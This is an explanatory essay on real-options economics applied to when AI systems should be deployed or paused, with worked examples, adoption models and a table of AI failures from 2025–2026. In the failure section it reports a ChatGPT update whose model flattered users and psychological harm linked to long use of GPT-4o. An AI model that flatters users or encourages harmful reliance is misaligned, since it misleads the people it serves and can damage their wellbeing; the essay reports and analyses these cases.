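# The Option Value of Waiting Before Deploying New AI Capabilities

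## What makes waiting worth something?

The option value of waiting is how much more a decision is worth when the decision-maker can postpone it than when the choice is now or never. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to analyse decisions about forests, highways and factories. They call the opportunity to act now or later a real option because it resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. An organisation that could deploy a new AI system today often has a similar option, because it can instead watch for a while and then decide.

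This choice faces both adopters, which use AI systems made by others, and frontier developers, which build and release the most capable models. Either may discover a serious flaw after deployment that it might have found with smaller losses by waiting. But waiting also means losing what a good system would have earned in the meantime.

### One adopter and one tool

Take an insurance company that is considering an AI agent to update its customer records. The company puts the probability that the agent is seriously flawed at 0.3. Call this prior probability μ. A sound agent brings a gain of 100 (in thousands of dollars, say). A flawed one corrupts records in ways that switching it off later cannot repair, and the loss is 150. Deploying now is worth

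0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.

The figure is positive, and that would be enough to justify deployment under a conventional net-present-value calculation, which adds up expected gains and losses and discounts the later ones.

Now let the company wait a year, and suppose that any flaw is sure to come to light in that time, through other customers' troubles or somebody's tests. If a flaw appears, the company walks away and loses nothing. If none appears, it deploys, but the gain comes a year late, and the company values a benefit a year away at only 0.9 of the same benefit today. Call this discount factor δ. Waiting is worth

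0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63.

The option is therefore worth 63 − 25 = 38. The company should be willing to pay up to 38 for terms that let it decide next year instead of now.

It does not need anything like certainty that the flaw will surface. Let V be the value of deploying now (positive, as here), D the loss from a flawed system, and q the chance that a year's wait reveals a flaw if there is one. A company that waits and hears nothing goes ahead. It ends up with everything that deployment today would have brought, one year later, except that it escapes the loss in a fraction q of the flawed cases. So waiting is worth δ(V + qμD), and it beats deploying now when

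δqμD > (1 − δ)V.

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids. The right side is the cost of getting the venture's value a year late. For the insurance company, the two sides are 40.5q and 2.5, so q only has to exceed about 6 percent for waiting to be worthwhile.

| Loss if flawed (D) | Chance of discovery (q) | Deploy now | Wait a year | Loss avoided, δqμD | Cost of delay, (1 − δ)V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
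| 150 | 1 | 25 | 63 | 40.5 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 25 | 42.8 | 20.3 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 25 | 24.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 64 | 63 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

In the bottom row the loss is only 20, and deploying now is slightly better than waiting, 64 against 63, even though the company would be certain to learn the truth by waiting. The two choices are equal when the loss is about 23. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose the company keeps backups, so that it recovers part of the 150 when it withdraws a flawed agent. The backups would have to recover about 84 percent of the loss before deploying immediately became the better choice.

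A quiet year is also informative. If q is 0.5, one quiet year lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.30 to about 0.18, and a second lowers it to about 0.10. If the company reapplies the rule each year, it should keep waiting after the first quiet year and deploy after the second.

### When the option is worth nothing

Four things have to hold, and if any one of them fails the 38 falls to zero.

Waiting has value only if the adopter can postpone. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives two exceptions: a firm's patent or mineral lease is about to expire, or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. The firm then faces a now-or-never choice, and the ordinary net-present-value rule is correct.

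Waiting is worth something only if some of the loss from deploying would be irreversible. Pindyck counts advertising and the costs of hiring, training and firing workers as wholly or partly irrecoverable. An organisation that reorganises its work around an AI tool will have plenty of similar costs, even if the tool does no damage.

Waiting is worth something only if the adopter can learn more in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about environmental decisions. Being unsure is therefore no reason to wait unless the uncertainty is about to shrink. The insurance company example assumes that information arrives while the company does nothing, which requires someone else to deploy or test the agent, and some flaws may appear only in use.

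Finally, the news must be able to change the decision. Suppose a flawed agent, once repaired, would still bring a gain of 10. The company would deploy it either way, so knowing about the flaw in advance is worth nothing. The condition also applies to tools that look bad at first. If μ rises to 0.5, deploying now is worth −25, so an adopter that must decide now or never declines. An adopter that can wait might still change its mind after a year without bad news, but only if q exceeds one third, because below that the lack of bad news is too weak a signal.

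Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, observes that the ability to postpone a decision has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn, and that learning has value only because the decision-maker can still postpone.

People also wait because next year's product will be better or cheaper. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA (2023) distinguishes this from waiting for information, arguing that delay can beat acting now only if the decision-maker will be better informed later or the act itself will have become more worthwhile. If an agent that everyone knows to be sound brings 100 this year or 120 in next year's version, a buyer who can afford only one should wait at δ = 0.9 (108 against 100), even though there is nothing to learn by waiting. If upgrading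 is free, the buyer should take this year's version now and replace it next year. The distinction matters in practice because better testing weakens the reason to wait for news of flaws but not the reason to wait for a cheaper model, which belongs with the adopter's wider purchasing decision.

### From forests to factories

The theory began with decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it when nobody yet knows how much the area will be worth. Only preservation leaves both options open, because development can't be undone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices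 more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. The insurance company's 38 doesn't depend on risk aversion either, since it is calculated only from averages. In both cases, the reason to wait is the chance to act on better information.

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value quasi-option value. It is not quite the same as the measure that investment economists later used, although Fisher argued that the two were formally equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, built on earlier work by Mensink and Requate to show how they differ. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits. In the insurance example, waiting is worth 63 with learning and 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 without it, so the quasi-option value is 40.5, which is the left side of the rule. The investment economists' measure is the best the company can do when it may postpone minus the best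 it can do when it may not. This difference is 38, and it is the option value of waiting as the term is used here.

The difference between quasi-option value and the option value of waiting matters when the loss is only 20. The quasi-option value is still 5.4, because learning would be useful to a company that had decided to wait, but the option value of waiting is zero, because the company should not wait. Anyone who reports a positive "option value" as grounds for delay therefore has to say which of the two they mean.

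*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a working paper published in a journal in 1983, extended the argument from land to business investment. Bernanke wanted to explain why investment sometimes collapses across a whole economy at once. The working paper states the insurance company's rule in words: a firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will show the commitment to be a mistake, times the size of the mistake. Uncertainty that will not shrink soon does not affect the decision.

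Only bad news appears in that comparison. Bernanke called this the bad news principle in the 1983 article, and Maoz (2004) explains why good news drops out in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. An investor who commits now and one who waits for good news both collect the profits that follow it, so they differ only in what happens before then. For the insurance company, the size of the gain matters a little because waiting delays it, but the gain from a sound agent would have to rise from 100 to about 643 before deploying at once became the better choice. Pointing to how good a tool will be if it works is therefore a weak argument for deploying it despite worries about flaws.

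Bernanke also uses an urn of black and white marbles to show how the value of waiting fades. The urn represents the investor's belief, and each new observation adds one marble. Another marble can shift the proportions a great deal when the urn holds only a few, but hardly changes them when it holds hundreds. Waiting is therefore worth most when a technology has little track record, provided that the record is growing.

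### How far above cost?

Waiting a year and then making a final decision is a simplification, because information usually keeps coming and the decision-maker can keep putting the choice off. McDonald and Siegel solved this harder problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). They open with a proposed canal through Everglades National Park. The government can always build the canal later, but removing it would not bring back the old Everglades. In the version published in 1986, they report that for reasonable figures it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Dixit and Pindyck developed this work into a book-length theory of how firms should invest, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), and it is now usually named after them.

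Pindyck illustrates the problem with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Waiting is better until the probability of a price rise reaches 0.88, so a manager can be quite confident that the price will rise and still do better by waiting.

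In the continuous version the project's value, W, drifts up and down at random and the firm can pay a fixed cost I to acquire it at any time. The firm should invest when W first reaches

W* = [β / (β − 1)] × I.

The number β depends on three things: the yearly interest rate r, the payout rate k (the share of the project's value that it pays out each year, which the firm forgoes by waiting), and the volatility σ, meaning the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in W:

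β = ½ − (r − k)/σ² + √{[(r − k)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

With r and k both at 4 percent, the middle term is zero and β = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/σ²). At a volatility of 20 percent, β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost. At 40 percent, β is about 1.37 and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost.

*Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) gives the example of a factory that costs $100 million to build, with volatility of 20 percent. If the finished factory would be worth $101 million, the ordinary rule recommends building it for a profit of $1 million. But building also gives up the option to build later, which is worth about $25 million. The factory would have to be worth $200 million to cover both the construction cost and the lost option.

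These multiples should not be applied directly to AI tools. They assume a payout rate of 4 percent, which suits an apartment block better than software that may be obsolete in a few years and has to deliver its benefits quickly. If the payout rate is 20 percent and everything else stays the same, the required multiple drops from 2 to about 1.1 at 20 percent volatility, and from 3.7 to about 1.5 at 40 percent volatility. McDonald and Siegel also let the project's value fall to zero without warning, as when a rival's newer product makes an innovation useless, and found that a higher chance of such a collapse reduces the value of waiting. The factory's value also changes continuously, whereas news about a flaw tends to reach an adopter in bursts separated by long gaps, a pattern that the two-period rule fits better. The direction of the effects still applies to AI tools. More uncertainty that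 time will resolve raises the bar for acting now, and a larger yearly benefit forgone by waiting lowers it.

### Is everything irreversible?

Some critics distrust talk of irreversibility and option value because time runs one way, which makes every act, and every failure to act, irreversible. Sunstein (2008) grants this point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* and gives two examples. Someone who plays tennis instead of working this afternoon never gets the afternoon back. If an oil project in Alaska is delayed by five years, the oil is not available in the years when it otherwise would have been. On the critics' view, nobody can follow the advice to "do nothing irreversible", and an appeal to option value may be just a respectable name for preferring the status quo.

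This is right about the word "irreversible". Manson (2007) separates its thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and writers on precaution easily shift between them. But the insurance company's calculation relied on a difference in how the company can respond to news, not on a division between reversible and irreversible acts. If the company waits and the news is good, it can still deploy a year later, but if it deploys and the news is bad, it cannot get the records back. MichaelA frames the useful question similarly: if we later wish we had not done this, how much of the effect will remain, either because it does not fade by itself or because we cannot undo it?

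Sunstein also calls a loss irreversible when it differs in kind from anything one might receive in exchange, such as the extinction of a species. Such losses are hard to include in D, which assumes that losses and gains can be measured on the same scale. A deployment that could kill people raises the same problem, which option value does not resolve.

The objection that delay can also eliminate options is stronger. The right-hand side of the rule already includes the lost year, but the risk of losing the opportunity altogether needs to be added. If there is some chance that the insurance company will be unable to deploy at all next year, because the supplier withdraws the offer or a competitor has taken the business, the 63 falls by the same proportion. Waiting remains the better choice until that chance reaches about 60 percent.

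Delay can also do irreparable harm. The OECD chapter describes climate policy as irreversible on both sides, since money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if warming proves mild, and more serious warming can't be undone. Sunstein concludes that keeping options open may require acting first and learning afterwards. The same could hold for an AI system that detects cancers its users would otherwise miss. Waiting a year would irreversibly harm the patients it would have helped in that time, and their losses should be counted against delay along with the forgone revenue. On the insurance company's figures, waiting would be a mistake if it did more than 38 of such extra harm, no matter how much the company learned.

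## Do failures come to light without anyone deploying?

The insurance company could learn by waiting only because someone else was using or testing the agent. If every possible adopter waits, the only new information is what researchers and testers can find without general use. Economists who model AI adoption have given opposite advice about delay, largely because they assume different sources of information.

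### News that arrives by itself

Suppose that outsiders will eventually find any flaw, however few organisations use the system. If there is a flaw, let ε be the yearly rate at which it surfaces, so that it takes 1/ε years to surface on average. This is bad-news learning, in which a single visible failure proves the system flawed, while the absence of visible failures slowly raises confidence in it. *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (Frick and Ishii, 2024) gives the example of surgery, where an unsafe procedure may cause complications that the press reports widely, but a safe one makes no news.

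A flaw stays hidden for t years with probability e^(−εt). By Bayes' rule, the probability p that the system is sound after t quiet years is

p = (1 − μ) / [(1 − μ) + μe^(−εt)].

If μ is 0.3, the odds that the system is sound start at 7 to 3, and t years in which no failure comes to light multiply them by e^(εt). At ε = 1, one such year raises the odds to about 19 to 3, or 86 percent confidence that the system is sound.

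To see when an adopter should stop waiting, let a sound system be worth +1 and a flawed one −1, with no way back after adoption. Adopting at confidence p is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Now let the adopter put the decision off for a very short time dt. With probability (1 − p)ε dt a flaw surfaces in that time, and the adopter saves 1. Otherwise it has merely delayed a payoff of 2p − 1, at a cost of r(2p − 1)dt. It should keep waiting as long as

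(1 − p)ε > r(2p − 1),

and adopt once p reaches

p* = (ε + r) / (ε + 2r).

Looking one moment ahead is enough to decide whether to keep waiting. As time passes without news of a failure, the left side falls and the right side rises, so once waiting another moment is no longer worthwhile, neither is waiting longer. Frick and Ishii derive the same cutoff for a single adopter who gets all its news from outside sources such as watchdog agencies and professional critics, although they mainly study what happens when many adopters wait for one another.

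With r at 0.1 and a starting confidence of 0.7, the rule gives these waits:

| Rate ε (per year) | Average time for a flaw to surface | Confidence needed | Quiet time before adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.67 | none |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 0.75 | 1.26 years |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 0.83 | 1.91 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.92 | 1.55 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 0.98 | 0.72 years |
| 12 | 1 month | 0.99 | 0.33 years |

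At ε = 1, waiting 1.55 years and then adopting if no flaw has surfaced is worth 0.54, against 0.40 for adopting immediately. The best wait is longest when flaws surface at a moderate rate. If flaws surface within weeks, the adopter should wait until it is nearly certain that the system is sound, which takes only four months. If they take ten years to surface, it should adopt immediately, because information about flaws would arrive too slowly to justify giving up the benefits of adoption in the meantime. It would do so without being any surer that the system is sound.

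If a sound system gains the adopter G and a flawed one loses it D, the adopter should wait until the odds that the system is sound reach (D/G)(1 + ε/r). The insurance company had G = 100, D = 150 and δ = 0.9, which corresponds to r of about 0.105. A yearly discovery chance of 0.5 corresponds to ε = 0.69. The company then needs odds of about 11 to 1, which it reaches after 2.3 years with no failure discovered. This is close to the two years given by the simpler yearly rule.

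### An economy that learns with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply bad-news learning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. With probability μ, there will be a disaster, meaning that the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses. If so, the disaster arrives at rate ε, and each sector using the technology then has probability s of being unable to switch back. Their example is secondary education, where schools may be unable to get rid of language models even after it is clear that students are learning less.

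The timing of the disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so society learns equally fast whether all of them adopt it or none do. Holding back therefore reduces output without slowing learning.

Let Y₁ and Y₀ be a sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, growing at rates g₁ and g₀, and let the yearly damage in a sector after a disaster be h times Y₁. When h is at least 1 and the new technology suits every sector equally well, a planner who weighs gains and losses for society as a whole should let a sector switch if

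Y₁ − Y₀ > μεs × [Y₀/(r − g₀) + (h − 1)Y₁/(r − g₁)].

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μεs is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and the sector can't switch back to the old technology. The bracket is that sector's loss, which is everything the old technology would have produced from then on, plus all future damage beyond what the new technology produces.

Sectors with little potential for harm meet the condition first. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and Y₁ grows relative to Y₀, so more sectors meet it. Adoption is therefore gradual, and it typically speeds up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which μ starts at 0.2, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The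 discount rate is 4 percent and the old technology grows at 2 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

A better technology can spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities. At a 4 percent discount rate, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6 percent forever has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. At 3.8 percent growth, the present value is 500. Faster growth also moves more of the technology's total value into the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it. The first sectors still adopt earlier when growth is faster, after about 9 years instead of 18 on these figures, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner, but the most dangerous sectors have to wait longer. Where damage would be smaller than the technology's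 output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on the 20-year average delay before a disaster, so they are not forecasts. If the average delay is one year and everything else stays the same, full adoption takes about 7 years at the slower growth rate and 7.6 at the faster one. The effect of growth also depends on the damage being permanent. If society could repair the harm in five years, its present value would be about 4.8 at the slower growth rate and 5.0 at the faster one, and most of the reason for extra caution would disappear.

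The value of delay depends most on the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harms without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman adopt this assumption for simplicity and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which a tester can attempt in a closed network, but much less so for mass unemployment, another harm they list, because nobody can observe it until employers have replaced workers. They name learning from early adoption as a subject for future work.

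### Learning through use

Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (a later version appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025). A planner chooses the share x of the economy that adopts AI in the first of two periods, then chooses again in the second. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. If AI is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b, and the planner discovers the harm after the first period with probability x. Full adoption is therefore certain to reveal whether AI is harmful, while zero adoption reveals nothing.

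Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who considered only one period would adopt if μ were below b/d, or 0.25.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible, in the sense that the planner can end it in the second period, although the damage already done remains. Full adoption is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

If μ is 0.3, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2. But the planner will continue only if AI proves harmless, and that prospect is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, for a total of 0.43. The planner in effect pays 0.2 for information. Waiting is worth nothing, because after a period without adoption the planner knows no more than before and still has no reason to adopt. Full adoption pays for any μ up to

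(1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9/4.9,

or about 0.39.

Now let adoption be irreversible, so that whatever share adopts in the first period must continue in the second. The plan is worth

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The last term is the value of learning. It contains x because the chance of discovering harm rises with adoption, and 1 − x because the discovery can save only the part of the economy that hasn't yet adopted. On its own this term is largest when exactly half the economy adopts. The planner should go above half if AI looks worthwhile on present evidence and below half if it doesn't:

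x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)].

When μ is 0.2, the best initial share of the economy to adopt AI is 68.5 percent. Adopting at that share is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for none. Full adoption is best only when μ is below about 0.15. When μ is between 0.25 and about 0.29, a planner who would reject AI if there were nothing to learn should still let somewhat less than half the economy adopt it. Above about 0.29, the planner should not allow any adoption.

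Two of these limits differ from the ones in the January 2024 draft. The reversible threshold in the draft contains d − δb, but the draft's own expression for the value of full adoption leads to d + δb. The draft's irreversible cutoff is equivalent to 0.33, where partial adoption is worth less than no adoption.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning". A laboratory finds any harm with probability q, whatever the level of adoption. If adoption is reversible, this doesn't affect the first-period decision, because the planner can act on the results whether or not it has already adopted. If adoption is irreversible, the laboratory gives the planner a reason to wait. In that case, with μ = 0.2, waiting for the results is worth 0.18 + 0.54q. That beats immediate full adoption once q exceeds 0.37, and it beats the best partial rollout, which reaches two thirds of the economy, once q exceeds about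 0.47.

| Source of news | Can adoption be undone? | Best initial share, μ = 0.2 | Best initial share, μ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Use | No | 68.5% | 44.5% |
| Laboratory, q = 0.5 | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory, q = 0.5 | No | 0% | 0% |

Learning through use can therefore slow adoption as well as speed it up. When adoption is irreversible, it makes a planner who would otherwise have adopted everywhere more cautious, and one who would otherwise have refused more willing to adopt. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) reaches a similar result without dividing time into two periods. In its model, each adopter keeps producing evidence for as long as it uses the technology, so the flow of information depends on how many have adopted so far. The planner tends to adopt more than it would without learning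 when confidence is low, and less when confidence is high. It is cautious because existing users are still producing evidence. If each adoption taught everything it could at once, the planner would gain nothing by delaying the next one.

Gans expects laboratory testing to work well where the process under study works the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs and building codes, and badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Testing can make a technology look worse or better than it is. A short trial of generative AI in schools might find that it makes assessment harder and demotivates students, but miss the personalised teaching that could follow later. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in its first weeks but change behaviour more broadly after deployment. However, Gans's model favours learning through use because it assumes that full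 adoption reveals the truth within one period, and many social effects would take longer than that to recognise.

### A few users first

Developers don't have to choose between a laboratory and the whole economy. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study beta testing, in which a developer releases a system to a limited group and then decides whether to release it to everyone. In their model a test on n users produces useful information with probability

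(n/κ)^a,

where κ is the number of users that makes information certain and the exponent a lies between 0 and 1. Suppose κ is 100,000 and a is 0.5. A test on 1,000 users then has a 10 percent chance of being informative, and a test on 25,000 has a 50 percent chance. The first users teach the most.

Both of the earlier assumptions about learning are limiting cases of this formula. As a approaches 0, a tiny group is enough to settle the question, much as a perfect laboratory would. As a approaches 1, with κ equal to the whole population, the chance of learning becomes proportional to adoption, as in Gans's model. The disagreement over delay is therefore partly about how much a small trial can reveal.

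If a system already looks beneficial on balance, Guerreiro and colleagues find that immediate release to everyone is best. If it doesn't, and release is reversible, the best test size is

n = κ × (aΛM/κ)^(1/(1 − a)),

up to a maximum of κ. Here M is the population and Λ is the expected future gain from learning, per person, divided by the expected cost of exposing one more user now. In a population of one million with Λ at 0.1, the figures above give a test on 25,000 users. If the cost of exposing each user doubles, the best test shrinks to 6,250. Greater danger calls for a smaller trial, but never for no trial at all.

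That last conclusion comes from the model's assumptions. An exponent below 1 makes the very first users extremely informative for their number, and the model leaves out the fixed cost of running a test. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that with fixed costs some systems would be neither tested nor released. The formula also overstates how much small tests reveal about rare flaws. If a flaw harms one user in 10,000, independently of the others, a test on 100 users has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it, and a test on 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance. For a flaw like this, the information from a small test is roughly proportional to its size, which is closer to Gans's assumption.

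Even an informative test leaves some doubt, because first-period effects may differ from long-run effects. A developer may therefore be right to withdraw a system whose estimated harm is small if the estimate is still very uncertain.

Their treatment of irreversible release is less convincing. They represent it by giving the second period no weight, which automatically makes testing worthless and leaves only a choice between releasing and forbidding. Gans's irreversible case shows that a limited release can commit only the people who take part and still protect everyone else. Whether it does depends on the form of the release. A developer can close a thousand testers' accounts on its own servers, but it can't recall the model once a thousand people have downloaded it, and any of them may pass it on.

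Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Glasswing shows that a frontier developer will sometimes delay general release of a finished model, but it doesn't show how much a small group of users can reveal about the effects on everyone else.

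### What a pause has to contain

In 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, takes nearly the opposite view. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, he accepts that the risks are real but says "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Each position depends on a belief about where information about the risks comes from. The formula for silence gives a way to check what a pause could achieve.

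Suppose the probability of a serious flaw is 0.3 and a developer wants it down to 0.05 before deploying. The developer then has to wait 2.1/ε years without finding a flaw, where 1/ε is the average number of years that work done during the pause would take to expose one. If that average is about three months, a six-month pause is enough. If it is one year, the pause has to last about two years, and if it is ten years, the pause has to last 21 years.

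If nobody is looking for failures, ε is zero and the probability stays at 0.3 however long the pause lasts. An uneventful pause is reassuring only to the extent that someone was using or testing the system and would have noticed a failure.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument for general readers, says that the case for a pause depends on learning during it, and that if such learning is impossible, only someone who is very worried should hold back. In the reversible example above, "very worried" means a μ above 0.39.

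The 2023 letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Better protocols could speed up the discovery of flaws later or reduce the damage they do. But a protocol doesn't lower the probability that a particular system is flawed until someone applies it to that system, and the letter proposed pausing before training, when the next system would not yet exist. During such a pause, testers could examine only older models, and would learn about the next one only to the extent that it shares their flaws. If the pause came between training and release, they could test the new system itself.

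A pause also has to be designed for the harm that people fear. Halting release completely loses little information about flaws that an expert can provoke deliberately, such as a willingness to help with cyberattacks, if testers have full access and enough time. But if the concern is how a capability affects the way students learn or firms hire, a complete halt removes the main source of evidence. A pause on general release would then produce more evidence if it included a limited trial with real users that the developer could end and that ran long enough for the effect to appear.

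Waiting also has option value only if the results can change the decision, which they can't if the developer will release the system on a fixed date whatever the testers find. To avoid this, the developer can state before the pause begins which findings would extend it and how much testing without such findings would end it.

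## How soon do AI failures surface, and what do they say about the next system?

How long an adopter should wait depends on ε, the yearly rate at which a flaw comes to light, which the adopter can estimate only from past failures. Even a high rate is of little use if the people who encounter failures don't report them, or if the failures occur in a system other than the one the adopter would deploy.

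### From four days to 21 months

Developers took between four days and 21 months to repair or withdraw the systems in these six cases, which came to light in 2025 and 2026.

| Failure | Released | Became public | Repaired | Release to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update that flattered users | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | 4 days |
| Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Cause confirmed 23 April 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
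| Faults in the infrastructure running Claude | By early August 2025 | Early August 2025 | Early September 2025 | About a month |
| Claude Code set to reason less by default | 4 March 2026 | March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| ChatGPT's odd references to goblins | 13 November 2025 | Spring 2026 | Partly, by April 2026 | 5 months or more |
| Psychological harm linked to long use of GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | By 6 November 2025 | Retired 13 February 2026 | 21 months |

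The quickest case involved sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, got through the company's checks. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that it behaved slightly oddly, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The problem was plain after two days of general use because anyone could notice it in a single conversation.

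Anthropic's users noticed problems well before the company could explain them. In March and April 2026, they complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for reasoning, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief that hurt the quality of the code. Each change reached different users at different times, so the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The bug had passed human and automated code review and appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic's staff missed it partly because two unrelated experiments masked it. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began complaining about the effects of infrastructure faults in early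 August 2025, but the company opened an investigation only late that month.

The harm linked to long use of GPT-4o took far longer to surface. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had caused or contributed to suicides, psychological harm and financial ruin. OpenAI retired the model the following February and gave declining traffic as the reason. But The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, and To Vima reports that most involve GPT-4o. This majority doesn't show that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models, because a great many people used it for a long time.

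PolitiFact reports that OpenAI had already seen signs in its data that some users were forming emotional connections with the chatbot. But a harm that builds up in one person over weeks or months is not visible in any single exchange, and someone still has to work out whether the chatbot contributed to it. The April 2025 rollback didn't help with this, since it only returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

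These delays matter more because developers replace their models so quickly. Between March 2025 and June 2026, the median gap between models that set a new record on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index was 48 days. The pace has not slowed much since. TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* reports a gap of 75 days between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026. Flattery surfaced while the model was still new, but by the time of the seven lawsuits over GPT-4o, its successor GPT-5 had been on the market for three months.

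Suppose an adopter puts the probability of a serious flaw at 0.3 and waits 48 days without hearing of a failure. If such a flaw takes a month to surface on average, the probability falls to about 0.08. If it takes 18 months, the probability falls only to 0.28, and by the end of the 48 days there is a newer model to consider. An adopter that always wants the latest model can therefore wait for quick failures to surface, but for slow ones it has to rely on evidence from older models.

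The six cases probably make discovery look faster than it is. A table like this can include only failures that have already surfaced, and nobody can yet have observed harm that a model released in 2026 causes after two years of use. All six cases come from two companies, and most of the details come from accounts those companies chose to publish.

### What silence proves

Suppose a system fails in a share f of its uses, independently from one use to the next. The probability that n uses pass without a failure is (1 − f)^n, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. This probability drops to 5 percent when fn is about 3. If n uses have produced no failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

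3/n.

After 10,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the insurance company has its agent update 50,000 records a year as planned, the agent could still corrupt 15 of them each year.

The bound holds only if somebody would have noticed and published any failure. If only a share s of failures becomes public, the rate of published failures is sf, and the bound on f rises to 3/(sn). If s is 1 percent, 10,000 uses without a published failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 percent.

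It is also easy to overstate n, the number of independent trials. A thousand nearly identical tasks at one company may amount to little more than one trial. For a harm that takes six months of regular use to develop, n is the number of people who have used the system regularly for six months, regardless of how many messages users have sent.

The discovery rate depends on the same quantities. If people use a system N times a year, a flaw surfaces at a rate of about

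ε = Nfs.

A flaw that causes one failure in every 100,000 uses will cause ten failures a year in a system that people use a million times a year. If half of those failures become public, ε is 5 and the flaw surfaces after about ten weeks on average. If only 1 percent do, ε is 0.1 and the average wait is ten years. In the earlier table of waiting times, an ε of 0.1 meant adopting at once, so poor reporting can lead adopters to deploy sooner even though they are no safer.

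News of a failure is often ambiguous. In the model of bad-news learning, one visible failure proves that a system is flawed, but the first public sign of trouble with Claude Code was customer complaints. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some customers felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints before it confirmed the faults. Complaints are weaker evidence than the model assumes because people also complain about systems that work normally. If complaints of a given intensity are twice as likely when a system is seriously flawed, they raise the probability of a serious flaw from 0.3 to only 0.46.

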